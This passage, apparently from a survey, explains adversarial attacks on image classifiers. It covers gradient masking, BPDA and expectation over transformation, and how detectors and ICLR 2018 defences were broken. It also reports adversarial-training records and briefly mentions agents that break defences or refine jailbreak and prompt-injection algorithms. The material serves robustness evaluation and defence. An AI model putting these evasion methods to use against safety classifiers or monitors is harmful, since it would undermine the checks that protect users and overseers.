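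Gradient masking stops projected gradient descent and most of the attacks in AutoAttack, because they follow the gradient. Athalye and colleagues describe three forms of it:

- Shattered gradients: some step of the computation has no usable derivative.
- Stochastic gradients: the defence adds randomness, so the gradient points in a different direction each time the attacker computes it.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients: the image passes through a very long chain of computations, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous on the way back.

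#### Rounding the input

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the classifier receives the image. A value of 115 becomes 128, as does every other value from 112 to 143. Call the rounding function g. Its graph is a staircase, so its derivative is zero on each step and does not exist at the jumps. By the chain rule, the gradient for an original colour value is

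(gradient for the rounded value) × (derivative of g) = (gradient for the rounded value) × 0 = 0.

When the gradient is zero, each step of projected gradient descent adds α × sign(0) = 0, so the attack ends at the image where it started. If the attack starts from a random point instead, it only adds random noise.

The network is still easy to fool. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8 levels can lower 115 to 111, which rounds to 96 instead of 128, so the classifier receives a change of 32 levels. Rounding cancels any such change to a value of 125, because everything from 117 to 133 rounds to 128. If the colour values are evenly spread, about a quarter of them are close enough to a jump in the direction the attacker wants. Moving each of these by 32 levels gives an average change of 8 levels over all values, which is the most the attacker could achieve without the defence. For a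 classifier that computes a weighted sum, rounding therefore leaves the worst possible shift in the score roughly unchanged, although it makes the gradient attack fail completely.

The attacker can get a usable gradient by noticing that rounding changes each value only a little, so that g(x) ≈ x. The function that returns x itself, called the identity, has a derivative of 1. The attacker runs the image through the real defence, rounding included, but uses 1 in place of the derivative of g when computing the gradient:

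gradient of L(f(g(x))) ≈ gradient of L(f(z)) at z = g(x).

The example again starts from the value 115, with a step of 2 levels. If the gradient at the rounded value of 128 points downwards, the first step gives 113, which still rounds to 128, so the classifier's input does not change. The second step gives 111, which rounds to 96, and the attacker computes the next gradient from the changed image.

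Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It also works with substitutes other than the identity, as long as they resemble the original function and have a useful derivative. The attacker must still use the real function when computing the network's output. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute there too, the attack became much weaker against one defence and useless against another. Because BPDA's gradients are approximate, the attack often needs more rounds than it would with true gradients.

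Athalye and colleagues tried the method on a defence that used five image transformations, including rounding and JPEG compression. The paper that introduced the defence had reported over 60% accuracy for the strongest transformations. At the smallest budget in that paper, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the strongest one to 0%, and every image received the label that the attacker had chosen.

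Adaptive attacks also weaken compression defences in newer systems. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the defence, but 8.3% when the attack used BPDA to account for the compression. The uncertainty ranges are wide (28.3% to 51.7% and 1.7% to 16.7%) but do not overlap.

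#### Random defences

If a defence transforms the image at random, the attacker can average over the randomness. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so with k random draws

gradient of the average loss ≈ (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) ÷ k.

Averaging ten independent draws shrinks the random part of the gradient estimate to about a third of its size in a single draw. This technique, called expectation over transformation, worked against a defence that randomly switches off some of the network's units. The defence's original evaluation used an attack with only one gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step and reduced the defended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

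Another defence resizes a photograph to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a frame 331 pixels wide. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position, and its designers called an attack over many of them "computationally impossible". But an attacker can estimate the average gradient from only a few random combinations at each step. Athalye and colleagues reduced the defended network's accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the altered image in ten out of ten random trials.

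#### Long chains of computation

PixelDefend uses a generative model, a network that has learned what typical images look like, to replace each input with a more typical image nearby. It does this in many steps, and the gradient through them is a product of one factor per step, so it can become extremely small or large. Over 100 steps, factors of 0.8 give a product of about 0.0000000002, and factors of 1.2 give about 83 million. The PixelDefend paper describes an attack on the whole system as impractical for this reason and because of the computation required. The BPDA attack avoids the chain of steps by using a simpler function to compute the gradient.

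An attacker can also search only among images that the defence leaves unchanged. Let x = h(z), where h turns a list of numbers z into such an image, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The gradient then has to pass only through h and the classifier. Athalye and colleagues used this idea against Defense-GAN, a similar defence for handwritten digits, and found adversarial examples among the images that its generative model could produce. A perfect version of the defence would fail on these examples because it would leave them unchanged. The real version unintentionally altered them, and a second attack, using BPDA, succeeded only 45% of the time.

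#### The defences at ICLR 2018

These experiments were part of a study by Athalye and colleagues of the nine methods from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) whose authors claimed, but did not prove, robustness to white-box attacks. They kept to each paper's threat model, because breaking a defence with larger perturbations would not contradict the paper's claims. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking. Under the new attacks, six of these had between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the seventh, Defense-GAN, had 55%.

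| Defence | Accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations (strongest) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for brighter values. The 32.8% figure covers only images the network classified correctly before the attack. The two methods that did not rely on gradient masking were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for them.

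Gradient masking continued to mislead researchers after this study. Ensemble everything everywhere, a defence from 2024, runs a network on noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. A re-evaluation that year found that the randomness and the method of combining predictions masked the gradients. Standard adaptive techniques removed most of the apparent robustness.

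### Detectors

Some defences try to detect and reject adversarial examples without changing the classifier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. Some were neural networks trained on adversarial examples, and others tested for statistical differences between natural and altered images. The researchers compared an attacker who does not know the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its type and training method but not its parameters.

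One detector adds an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a network that recognises the ten digits. It flagged 98.5% of the examples from an attacker who did not know about it, and the network labelled half of the rest correctly, so the attack succeeded about 0.75% of the time. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack against the network with the extra class. It succeeded every time, and the average l2 change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. The detector failed because the attack already searches for an image that the network labels as a chosen digit, and the network cannot also label that image "adversarial".

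If the detector is a separate network, the attacker has to combine it with the classifier. Let D be the detector's output, which is positive when it flags the image. Carlini and Wagner gave the alarm its own class with the score

(D + 1) × (highest score among the ordinary classes).

If the highest ordinary score is 8, the alarm's score is higher, at 12, when D is 0.5 and lower, at 4, when D is −0.5. An ordinary targeted attack on this combined function therefore both fools the classifier and avoids the detector. This attack succeeded in every case against a separate detector for digits.

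Other detectors relied on peculiarities of the data. One used a statistical difference between natural and adversarial digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the edge of the image, where almost all MNIST pixels are exactly zero but attacks often change them. An attacker might avoid detection by leaving the edge alone, and the difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. Another detector flags images it rates as unlikely given the network's internal values, but on CIFAR-10 it rated 80% of adversarial examples as more likely than the original photographs.

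Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors they tested. Five added no robustness against an attacker who knew about them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Even against an attacker who did not know about them, six worked much less well than their designers had believed, partly because the original tests used weak attacks. For example, a detector for CIFAR-10 caught 99% of examples from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, it caught 81% while flagging 28% of natural images.

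### Does it help to keep the defence secret?

The results so far mostly assume that the attacker knows the defence, which a real attacker may not. Complete ignorance does make a difference, as the drop in accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% behind JPEG compression shows. But an attacker who knows only the type of defence can often build a substitute. Carlini and Wagner tested this by training one network with the eleventh class on each half of the training data, attacking one network and trying the resulting images on the other. The attack worked 98% of the time, as often as it did between two undefended networks, and the average change to the images was only 4% larger.

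A more recent experiment suggests that even the exact type may not matter much. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied purifiers, defences that try to remove adversarial changes before classification. Many now use diffusion models, networks that remove noise from an image in small steps. Wang and colleagues consider BPDA with the identity ineffective against these purifiers, so they computed gradients through one diffusion purifier, averaged over its randomness. They then tried the altered images on other purifiers without adapting the images to them. With a budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded on an average of 80.4% of images across purifiers based on filtering, compression and diffusion. They used only images that every system had classified correctly before the attack, to avoid counting existing errors.

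This experiment favours the attacker in one way, because every purifier was paired with the same classifier and the attacker had full access to it. Keeping the classifier secret would probably lower the success rate. Secrecy might matter more for other defences, such as image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from patches of clean images. Athalye and colleagues say that quilting may be stronger if the attacker does not know exactly how it chooses the patches. They still think any convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the network's architecture and training algorithm and send it queries.

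### When the attack pursues the wrong goal

An attack on a defended network can fail because its loss does not match what the attacker wants. Suppose the attacker has to fool a classifier and avoid a detector, and he maximises

(loss of the classifier) − (penalty from the detector).

Suppose an attack maximises the classifier's loss minus a penalty, and the detector flags any image with a penalty above zero. One altered image has a loss of 9 and a penalty of 3, for a score of 6. Another has a loss of 3 and no penalty, for a score of 3. The classifier mislabels both. The attack chooses the first image, which the detector rejects, even though the second would have worked. More rounds or a better search method would not help, because the search has already found the highest score.

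Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. They found inconsistent losses in many evaluations. An attacker can avoid this problem by picking a natural image from another class and changing the original image until the network's internal values for the two match. A detector that uses those values then has little to distinguish the altered image from a natural one.

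A loss can also describe the right goal and still be too hard to optimise. One detector that Carlini and Wagner tested runs the network 30 times with different units switched off and flags the image if the outputs vary too much. When they first attacked it with the combined score described above, it still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. The measure of variation depended on probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude during the search, so no fixed weight could balance it against the size of the change to the image. They had to design another loss. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a fairly effective defence.

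### Training on a fixed set of attacks

Training on adversarial examples can fail in a similar way if the examples come from a weak or fixed attack. The network learns to handle those examples, but the attacker can look for different ones. Thermometer Encoding reports 80% accuracy for a network trained and tested against an attack that the paper designed for the new encoding. The adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept it at 47%, so adding the defence made the network less robust. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same pattern in several later defences that had been combined with adversarial training.

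In another of the ICLR methods, the researchers attacked one network, saved the adversarial examples and added them to the training data of a second network. They also trained the second network on examples from one-step attacks on itself. They reported 16% accuracy under a strong attack with a budget of 0.015. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce this accuracy much further, but adversarial training with examples recomputed by a strong attack gave over 70% accuracy at the same budget.

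Defences also fail in this way outside image recognition, for example in programs that play the board game Go. Here the attacker is a program trained to beat one particular Go program, and the attack success rate is the share of games it wins. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tests several defences against a known attack, including training on positions that exploit the same weakness. Some of the defended programs withstood the known attack, but newly trained attackers could beat all of them. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the old one, which tricks the program into misjudging a ring of stones, so the training had not removed even the general weakness that the researchers already knew about.

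### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

By 2020, researchers widely accepted that they should test defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no authors did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by the time of their study. They selected thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented every one. Most provided no robustness, since their accuracy fell to that of an undefended or otherwise ordinary baseline.

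Tramèr and colleagues chose defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how many published defences fail. But they did not select defences for being easy to break, and they report on every one they initially chose. They sent their findings to the defences' authors. All but one group acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

Researchers had often tested their own defences by reusing an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without adjusting it to the new one. Others had attacked only part of their system or added unnecessary terms to the loss. Tramèr and colleagues used no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. In each case, they read the paper and the code, identified the component the defence depended on and tried to write a loss that ordinary gradient descent could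 optimise.

One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient becomes a poor guide for finding attacks. k-Winners-Take-All was designed to mask gradients, two years after the ICLR study had shown that masking was not a sound defence.

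### Signs of a failed attack

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a problem with the attack:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack should do at least as well, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change does not reach a success rate of 100%. With enough change, the attacker could replace the whole image.
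- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries per image, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger perturbation budget does not increase the success rate.

These checks take little effort, and they can expose a problem even in the defender's own results. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy under its white-box attack but 67% under a transferred black-box attack. That gap should have been a warning that the white-box attack was not working properly.

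Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published detailed evaluation guidelines in 2019, but defences with overestimated robustness kept appearing. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) argues that the guidelines are hard to apply and that following them does not guarantee a correct result. It proposes six measurements that a program can take while an attack runs. One checks whether the gradient is zero or cannot be computed. Another compares the loss at nearby points and warns if it varies wildly. A third checks whether the loss was still improving in the last steps, which would mean that the attack stopped too early. The original tests of thermometer encoding, for example, used only 7 steps.

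The paper also describes a programming error. Many implementations of projected gradient descent return the image from the last round, even if only an earlier one was adversarial. If an attack finds an adversarial example in round 60 but moves away from it by round 100, the program reports a failure. The paper identifies this fault in four widely used software libraries. Keeping the best image from any round fixes it.

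Such checks are most useful when they find a problem. Passing them does not prove that the attack was strong, because an attack can have smooth gradients and a steadily improving loss while optimising the wrong objective.

### Does adaptive evaluation depend too much on skill?

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that testers must tailor them to each defence. This makes it harder to compare defences or set a target, because two testers may get different attack success rates for the same network if one is more skilled or spends more time on it. A defence could also look robust because no expert has been interested enough to attack it. Anyone can repeat a fixed test such as AutoAttack, which avoids these differences between testers.

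Researchers can design a defence around a fixed test, so such a test works best as a minimum, with adaptive attacks added to it. A poor adaptive attack does no harm as long as the tester reports the highest success rate from any valid attack. Athalye and colleagues also ask for testable claims that state the attacker's budget and level of access. They recommend releasing the code and the trained network, which lets others improve on the original attack.

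How much human work an adaptive attack needs is open to debate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which breaks defences of language models with adaptive attacks, points out that simple algorithms defeat image defences far more effectively than any human could. This is compatible with the experience of Tramèr and colleagues, because gradient descent can search through thousands of pixel values, but in their study people had to find out why the search was failing and give it a better loss.

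#### AutoAdvExBench

Language models may be able to take over some of that diagnosis. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which an agent based on a language model has to break defences for image classifiers. The agent can receive the paper on the defence, its code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It may use any method to alter the images, with no limit on computing time. The defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy is less than half of its clean accuracy.

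To find real defences, the researchers searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 suitable ones with public code. They could run the code from only 46 of these, which provided 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from an online course that use the same ideas but have short, clear code.

In this first version of the study, the agents had to run each defence, make it differentiable, try a one-step attack and extend it to many steps. Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the real defences. It got 31 of the 51 running in the required form, made 22 differentiable, carried out a one-step attack on 13 and extended the attack to many steps on 11. Old software was one obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Another obstacle was gradient masking. In one case, the agent replaced a missing derivative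 with a formula that added up the pixel values, which gave no information about how to fool the network. When a gradient existed but did not help the attack, the agent never found the right correction.

The final version of the paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reports better results. The strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of the course defences and 37% of the real ones. Success on the course defences was a poor predictor of success on the real ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 79%, but Sonnet broke 13% of the real ones and Opus broke 30%.

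The 37% does not mean that the other 63% of real defences are robust, because the agents may have failed for reasons unrelated to the defence, such as old libraries. Even a perfect agent would not necessarily reach 100%, because a network with 87% clean accuracy and a true robust accuracy of 47% would count as unbroken under the benchmark's definition, and adversarial training can produce networks with figures close to these. Some of the defences have published attacks, which the models might have seen during training. Carlini, Rando and colleagues doubt this helped much, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

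These figures describe models from 2025 or earlier, and the latest model in the project's public record of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer agents write code much better and could well break more of the defences. The closest evidence from 2026 concerns attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly proposed an attack algorithm, tested it within a fixed computing budget and built on the results without human help. Their algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods for jailbreaks and prompt injections with white-box access. The agents did significantly worse without a library of earlier attacks to start from, so the experiment mainly shows that they can improve known methods. Breaking an unfamiliar image defence also requires working out why the known methods fail, and many of the agents in AutoAdvExBench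 got stuck at that step.

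## How far has training lowered attack success on images?

Adversarial training, the one approach that withstood the attacks in the ICLR 2018 study, has since produced most of the leading results on CIFAR-10. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' best network classified fewer than half of the test images correctly under attack at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The best networks now classify about three quarters correctly under AutoAttack.

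### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues instead minimise the loss after the worst allowed change to each image:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ within the budget ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. Neither can be solved exactly for a deep network, so training alternates between approximate solutions to the two. For CIFAR-10, one step goes as follows.

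1. Take a small batch of labelled training photographs.
2. Move each photograph to a random point within the budget of 8 levels, then run seven rounds of projected gradient descent (PGD) against the current network, with steps of 2 levels.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, using the altered photographs and their original labels.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly so that this loss falls, discard the altered photographs and take the next batch.

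The third step treats the altered photographs as fixed, although the attack would have produced different ones for different parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because it shows that the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point where the function reaches that maximum. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and PGD finds only approximate maxima. But in the experiments, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

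The theorem requires the worst change for the current parameters, so the program has to repeat the attack as the network learns. Suppose a classifier with two inputs computes the score 0.2x₁ − 0.1x₂, and a positive score is correct. The worst change lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε, which reduces the score by 0.3ε. If the program saves this change and training on it moves the weights to −0.1 and 0.2, the same change now raises the score by 0.3ε. The classifier looks immune when tested on the saved change, but the opposite change reduces its score by 0.3ε, as much as before.

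The inner attack also has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step gradient-sign attack at a large budget, the network learned to handle the narrow set of examples this attack produces but had no robustness to PGD. Training with PGD also failed on some small networks, which gave every image the same label although they could learn the task from unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 results therefore come from a network whose layers are ten times as wide as the standard design's.

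### TRADES

Adversarial training as described so far never shows the network a clean image. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed TRADES to use both versions. They start by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = error on clean inputs + share of inputs that the network gets right but an allowed change can flip.

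In the earlier example with 1,000 images, these are 5% and 28.5%, provided that the attack found every adversarial example. TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes the form that researchers use in practice, which for one labelled image amounts to

L(f(x), y) + β × KL(output for x', output for x).

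KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. The attack chooses x' to maximise this divergence. Suppose the network gives a picture of a cat a 90% probability of "cat" and 10% of "dog", and the attack changes these to 60% and 40%. The loss on the clean image is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.31. The total is 0.42 with β = 1 and 1.66 with β = 5, where almost all of it comes from the divergence.

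The weight β controls how much the training favours stable outputs over correct outputs on clean images. A higher β usually lowers clean accuracy and, up to a point, raises robust accuracy. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6, and clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and fell to 70.69% at β = 6. Earlier work had found that 5 was the best value for the WideResNet, an older type of network.

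### Robust overfitting

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) shows that after a certain point in adversarial training, the loss on attacked test images rises while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. An ordinary image classifier, by contrast, can usually keep training after it fits its training set without getting much worse on new images. On CIFAR-10 with an l2 budget of 128/255, stopping adversarial training early reduced the error under attack from 31.1% to 28.4%.

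The choice of checkpoint complicates comparisons between methods. The original PGD training matched the leading methods of the time when an earlier checkpoint was used, so some of those methods' apparent advantage may have come from when training stopped. Choosing the checkpoint on the test images would overstate robustness. The researchers who held the CIFAR-10 record in early 2023 avoided this by setting aside 1,024 training images and choosing the checkpoint that did best on them under PGD attack.

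### The record on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues measured the 46% in 2017 with 20 rounds of PGD. AutoAttack, which did not exist yet, would probably have given a lower figure. By 2019, researchers had added unlabelled photographs to the training data, using a normally trained network to label them. One network trained with these added photographs has 59.53% robust accuracy on RobustBench.

Later gains came mostly with synthetic images from generative models. The table gives results under AutoAttack at 8/255. The first number in a WideResNet's name is its depth in layers, and the second is its relative width. The last column is the attack success rate among images that the network classified correctly before the attack, calculated as 1 − robust accuracy ÷ clean accuracy.

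| Year | Network | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 88.54% | 64.20% | 27.5% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million | 87.50% | 63.38% | 27.6% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.11% | 25.5% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% | 27.2% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% | 24.2% |
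| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% |
| 2025 | ViT-L/2 | 50 million | 95.76% | 74.97% | 21.7% |

The 2024 result is from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The last row shows the largest network from Wu and colleagues, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. It has higher robust accuracy than the 2024 network but also a slightly higher attack success rate.

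#### What produced the gains

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of synthetic images by changing their share of the training data. A vision transformer trained only on CIFAR-10 had 56.85% accuracy under 40 rounds of PGD, compared with 73.77% when trained with nine synthetic images for every real one. Clean accuracy rose from 77.16% to 94.40%, which suggests that the synthetic images mainly prevented overfitting to the 50,000 real ones.

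The quality of the synthetic images matters as well as their number. Between 2021 and 2023, WideResNet-70-16 gained 4.6 points of robust accuracy with half as many synthetic images, because a better generator had produced them. The smaller WideResNet-28-10 gained 3.9 points, but its attack success rate fell only from 27.6% to 27.2%. It classified more images correctly before any attack, and attacks flipped almost the same share of those.

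Larger networks have contributed less to the record. In 2021, when two networks were trained on the same 100 million images, the one with 267 million parameters had robust accuracy 2.7 points higher than the one with 36 million. A redesign of the large WideResNet added only 0.4 points in 2023.

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger network and more images. They trained networks of eight sizes on datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted the loss under attack with formulas such as

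loss = A ÷ Nᵃ + B ÷ Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. With good synthetic images, N and D should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, the record network of early 2023 was too large for its training set. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computing, reached 71.59% instead of 70.69%. Scaling up further gave 73.71%, although the same formula predicts that gains will level off near 90%.

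Wu and colleagues gained mainly from longer training. Their large transformer went from 72.17% after 2,000 epochs to 74.97% after 10,000 (their full table gives 74.94%). An epoch here is one pass through as many images as CIFAR-10 contains. Both groups also used weight averaging, in which the final network uses a running average of the parameters from training. Bartoldson and colleagues computed each new average as 99.5% the previous average and 0.5% the latest values. Since both groups used weight averaging in their main experiments, their results do not show how much it contributes.

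#### The leaderboard in 2026

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) lists MeanSparse, a 2024 method, as the top entry on RobustBench with 75.28%, followed by the network of Bartoldson and colleagues. It omits the transformer of Wu and colleagues, which would rank between them.

All these figures come from standard AutoAttack, not from attacks designed for each network. This matters less for the WideResNets and the transformer, because they have no added component that could block the gradient. MeanSparse suppresses small deviations of a trained network's internal values from their means. That could flatten the gradient much as rounding does, so testing it with an adaptive attack is more important. A modestly stronger attack could erase its 1.6-point lead over the 2024 network.

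### What the robustness costs

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered images. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Training on synthetic images has reduced this loss. The networks of 2024 and 2025 have clean accuracies of 93.68% and 95.76%, while the best ordinarily trained networks are close to 100%.

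The second drawback is the amount of computing required. Each attack round needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a training step with a 10-round attack takes nine times as much computing as an ordinary one. Habibi and colleagues put the training of the 2024 network, which only sorts tiny photographs into ten classes, at 1.43 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By the rule of thumb that Bartoldson and colleagues use, training the language model Llama 7B took about 4 × 10²², only 28 times as many. At its reported speed, the large transformer of Wu and colleagues would need about 43 hours to train for 10,000 epochs on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

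Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the ideal size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training computation. The smaller network then needs less computation for each classification.

### More classes and larger images

CIFAR-10 is an easy task, and the same methods do much worse when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and images of the same size, Wu and colleagues' large transformer has 82.45% clean accuracy and 44.07% robust accuracy at the same budget. An attack therefore succeeds on 47% of the images that the network classifies correctly before the attack, more than twice the rate on CIFAR-10.

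ImageNet and CIFAR-10 scores are not directly comparable, because ImageNet's smaller budget of 4/255 makes the test easier and its thousand classes make it harder. Transformers already led the ImageNet leaderboard while WideResNets still led on CIFAR-10, so Wu and colleagues suspected that transformers only lacked data. Larger networks tend to have higher robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack.

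#### Do more data and larger networks help without adversarial training?

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 networks that had learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, without adversarial training. They report that ten times as much data lowers the attack success rate by 3.2% on average, and a network ten times as large lowers it by 13.4%. These are percentage points. Their formula for data is

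attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images),

which falls from about 36% for the smallest dataset to about 23% for the largest.

The effects of network size and data overlap because larger networks usually receive more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, ten times the data lowered the attack success rate by only 0.46 points, while ten times the size lowered it by 12.53 points. The quality of the data may matter more than its amount. The most robust network, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million selected images and had an attack success rate of 10.3%. Networks trained on about 155 times as many images came close to that rate but did not go below it.

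Unlike the CIFAR-10 record, these rates measure how well networks handle unusual pictures. The attacks were random shifts in colour or brightness, two kinds of geometric mask laid over the picture, manipulations with objects from another dataset, ordinary defects such as noise, and a set of artistic renditions. The changes could be any size, but no attack used gradients to search for one that would harm a particular network. The results therefore put no useful bound on worst-case accuracy at 4/255 or 8/255.

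Size seems to help much less against a white-box search. In the 2021 results on CIFAR-10, a network seven times as large had an attack success rate only 2.1 points lower. This compares a single pair of adversarially trained networks on another dataset, but it is a reason not to apply the 13.4-point figure to white-box attacks.

Zimmerli and colleagues also trained three networks on pictures with geometric masks. The networks learned to handle masks with new shapes and rotations but not new colours, so an attacker who knew this would only have to change the colour.

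### Robustness without adversarial training

Habibi and colleagues claim high robustness for a network trained without attacks. In their method, oscillatory predictive learning, the network's internal values are small vectors of fixed length. These vectors rotate over a few rounds, and neighbouring vectors pull each other towards agreement. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, then learns the labels. Training takes 358 times less computation than it did for the 2024 record.

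Habibi and colleagues report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which is higher than any figure in the table above. However, their network starts from random internal values, so they used a version of AutoAttack for random defences, with two attacks instead of four and gradients averaged over 20 draws. They accept that this result is not directly comparable with the leaderboard, and their other tests gave less favourable results.

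| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 86.81% |
| Square Attack (uses only the network's outputs) | 81.81% |
| AutoAttack for random defences | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 rounds | 76.10% |
| PGD on a separate ResNet-50, transferred | 70.59% |

The transferred attack was the most successful, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. It means that the white-box tests missed many adversarial examples. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the accuracy further, so 70.59% is only an upper bound. It is already slightly below the 70.69% of the adversarially trained network from 2023.

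The 16-point drop in accuracy is also unusually large if the ResNet-50 was trained normally. When Mądry and colleagues transferred a weaker, 7-round attack from a normally trained copy of their network, accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, from 87.3% to 86.0%.

Some of the evidence suggests that the effect is real. Square Attack succeeded less often than the gradient attacks, as it should when gradients are informative, and more rounds of PGD kept lowering accuracy. For the oscillating network without the predictive training, the transferred attack was weaker than the same version of AutoAttack, as expected, with accuracy of 67.05% and 64.98% respectively.

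The result also depends heavily on the dimension of the vectors. With two dimensions, the network has 76.63% robust accuracy. With four, clean accuracy rises to 92.06% and robust accuracy falls to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that two-dimensional vectors cannot move independently enough to follow an attack. Using two dimensions may instead make the gradients less useful to the attack without removing the adversarial examples. A tester could begin to separate these explanations by computing adversarial examples on the four-dimensional network, where the attack almost always works, and trying them on the two-dimensional one.

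## Can a proof replace testing by attack?

When one attack fails, a different attack might still succeed. A certificate is a mathematical proof that changing a given input within the perturbation budget cannot alter the network's output, so it covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which someone has such a proof. Many methods can fail to prove robustness even when no adversarial example exists, so certified accuracy may be too low, just as accuracy under attack may be too high. *LiST* (2026), which describes a way of training certifiable networks, combines the two bounds:

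certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from an annual contest between programs that check neural networks. One task used a published network with 3.6 million parameters that sorts small photographs into 200 classes. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, had 100 seconds for each of 200 images. It proved the network robust on 137, found adversarial examples for 38 and reached no verdict on 25. The true share of robust images is therefore between 68.5%, if none of the 25 undecided images is robust, and 81%, if all of them are. This range does not apply to the whole test set, because the task's designers had removed images that a simpler method could certify.

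### Interval bounds

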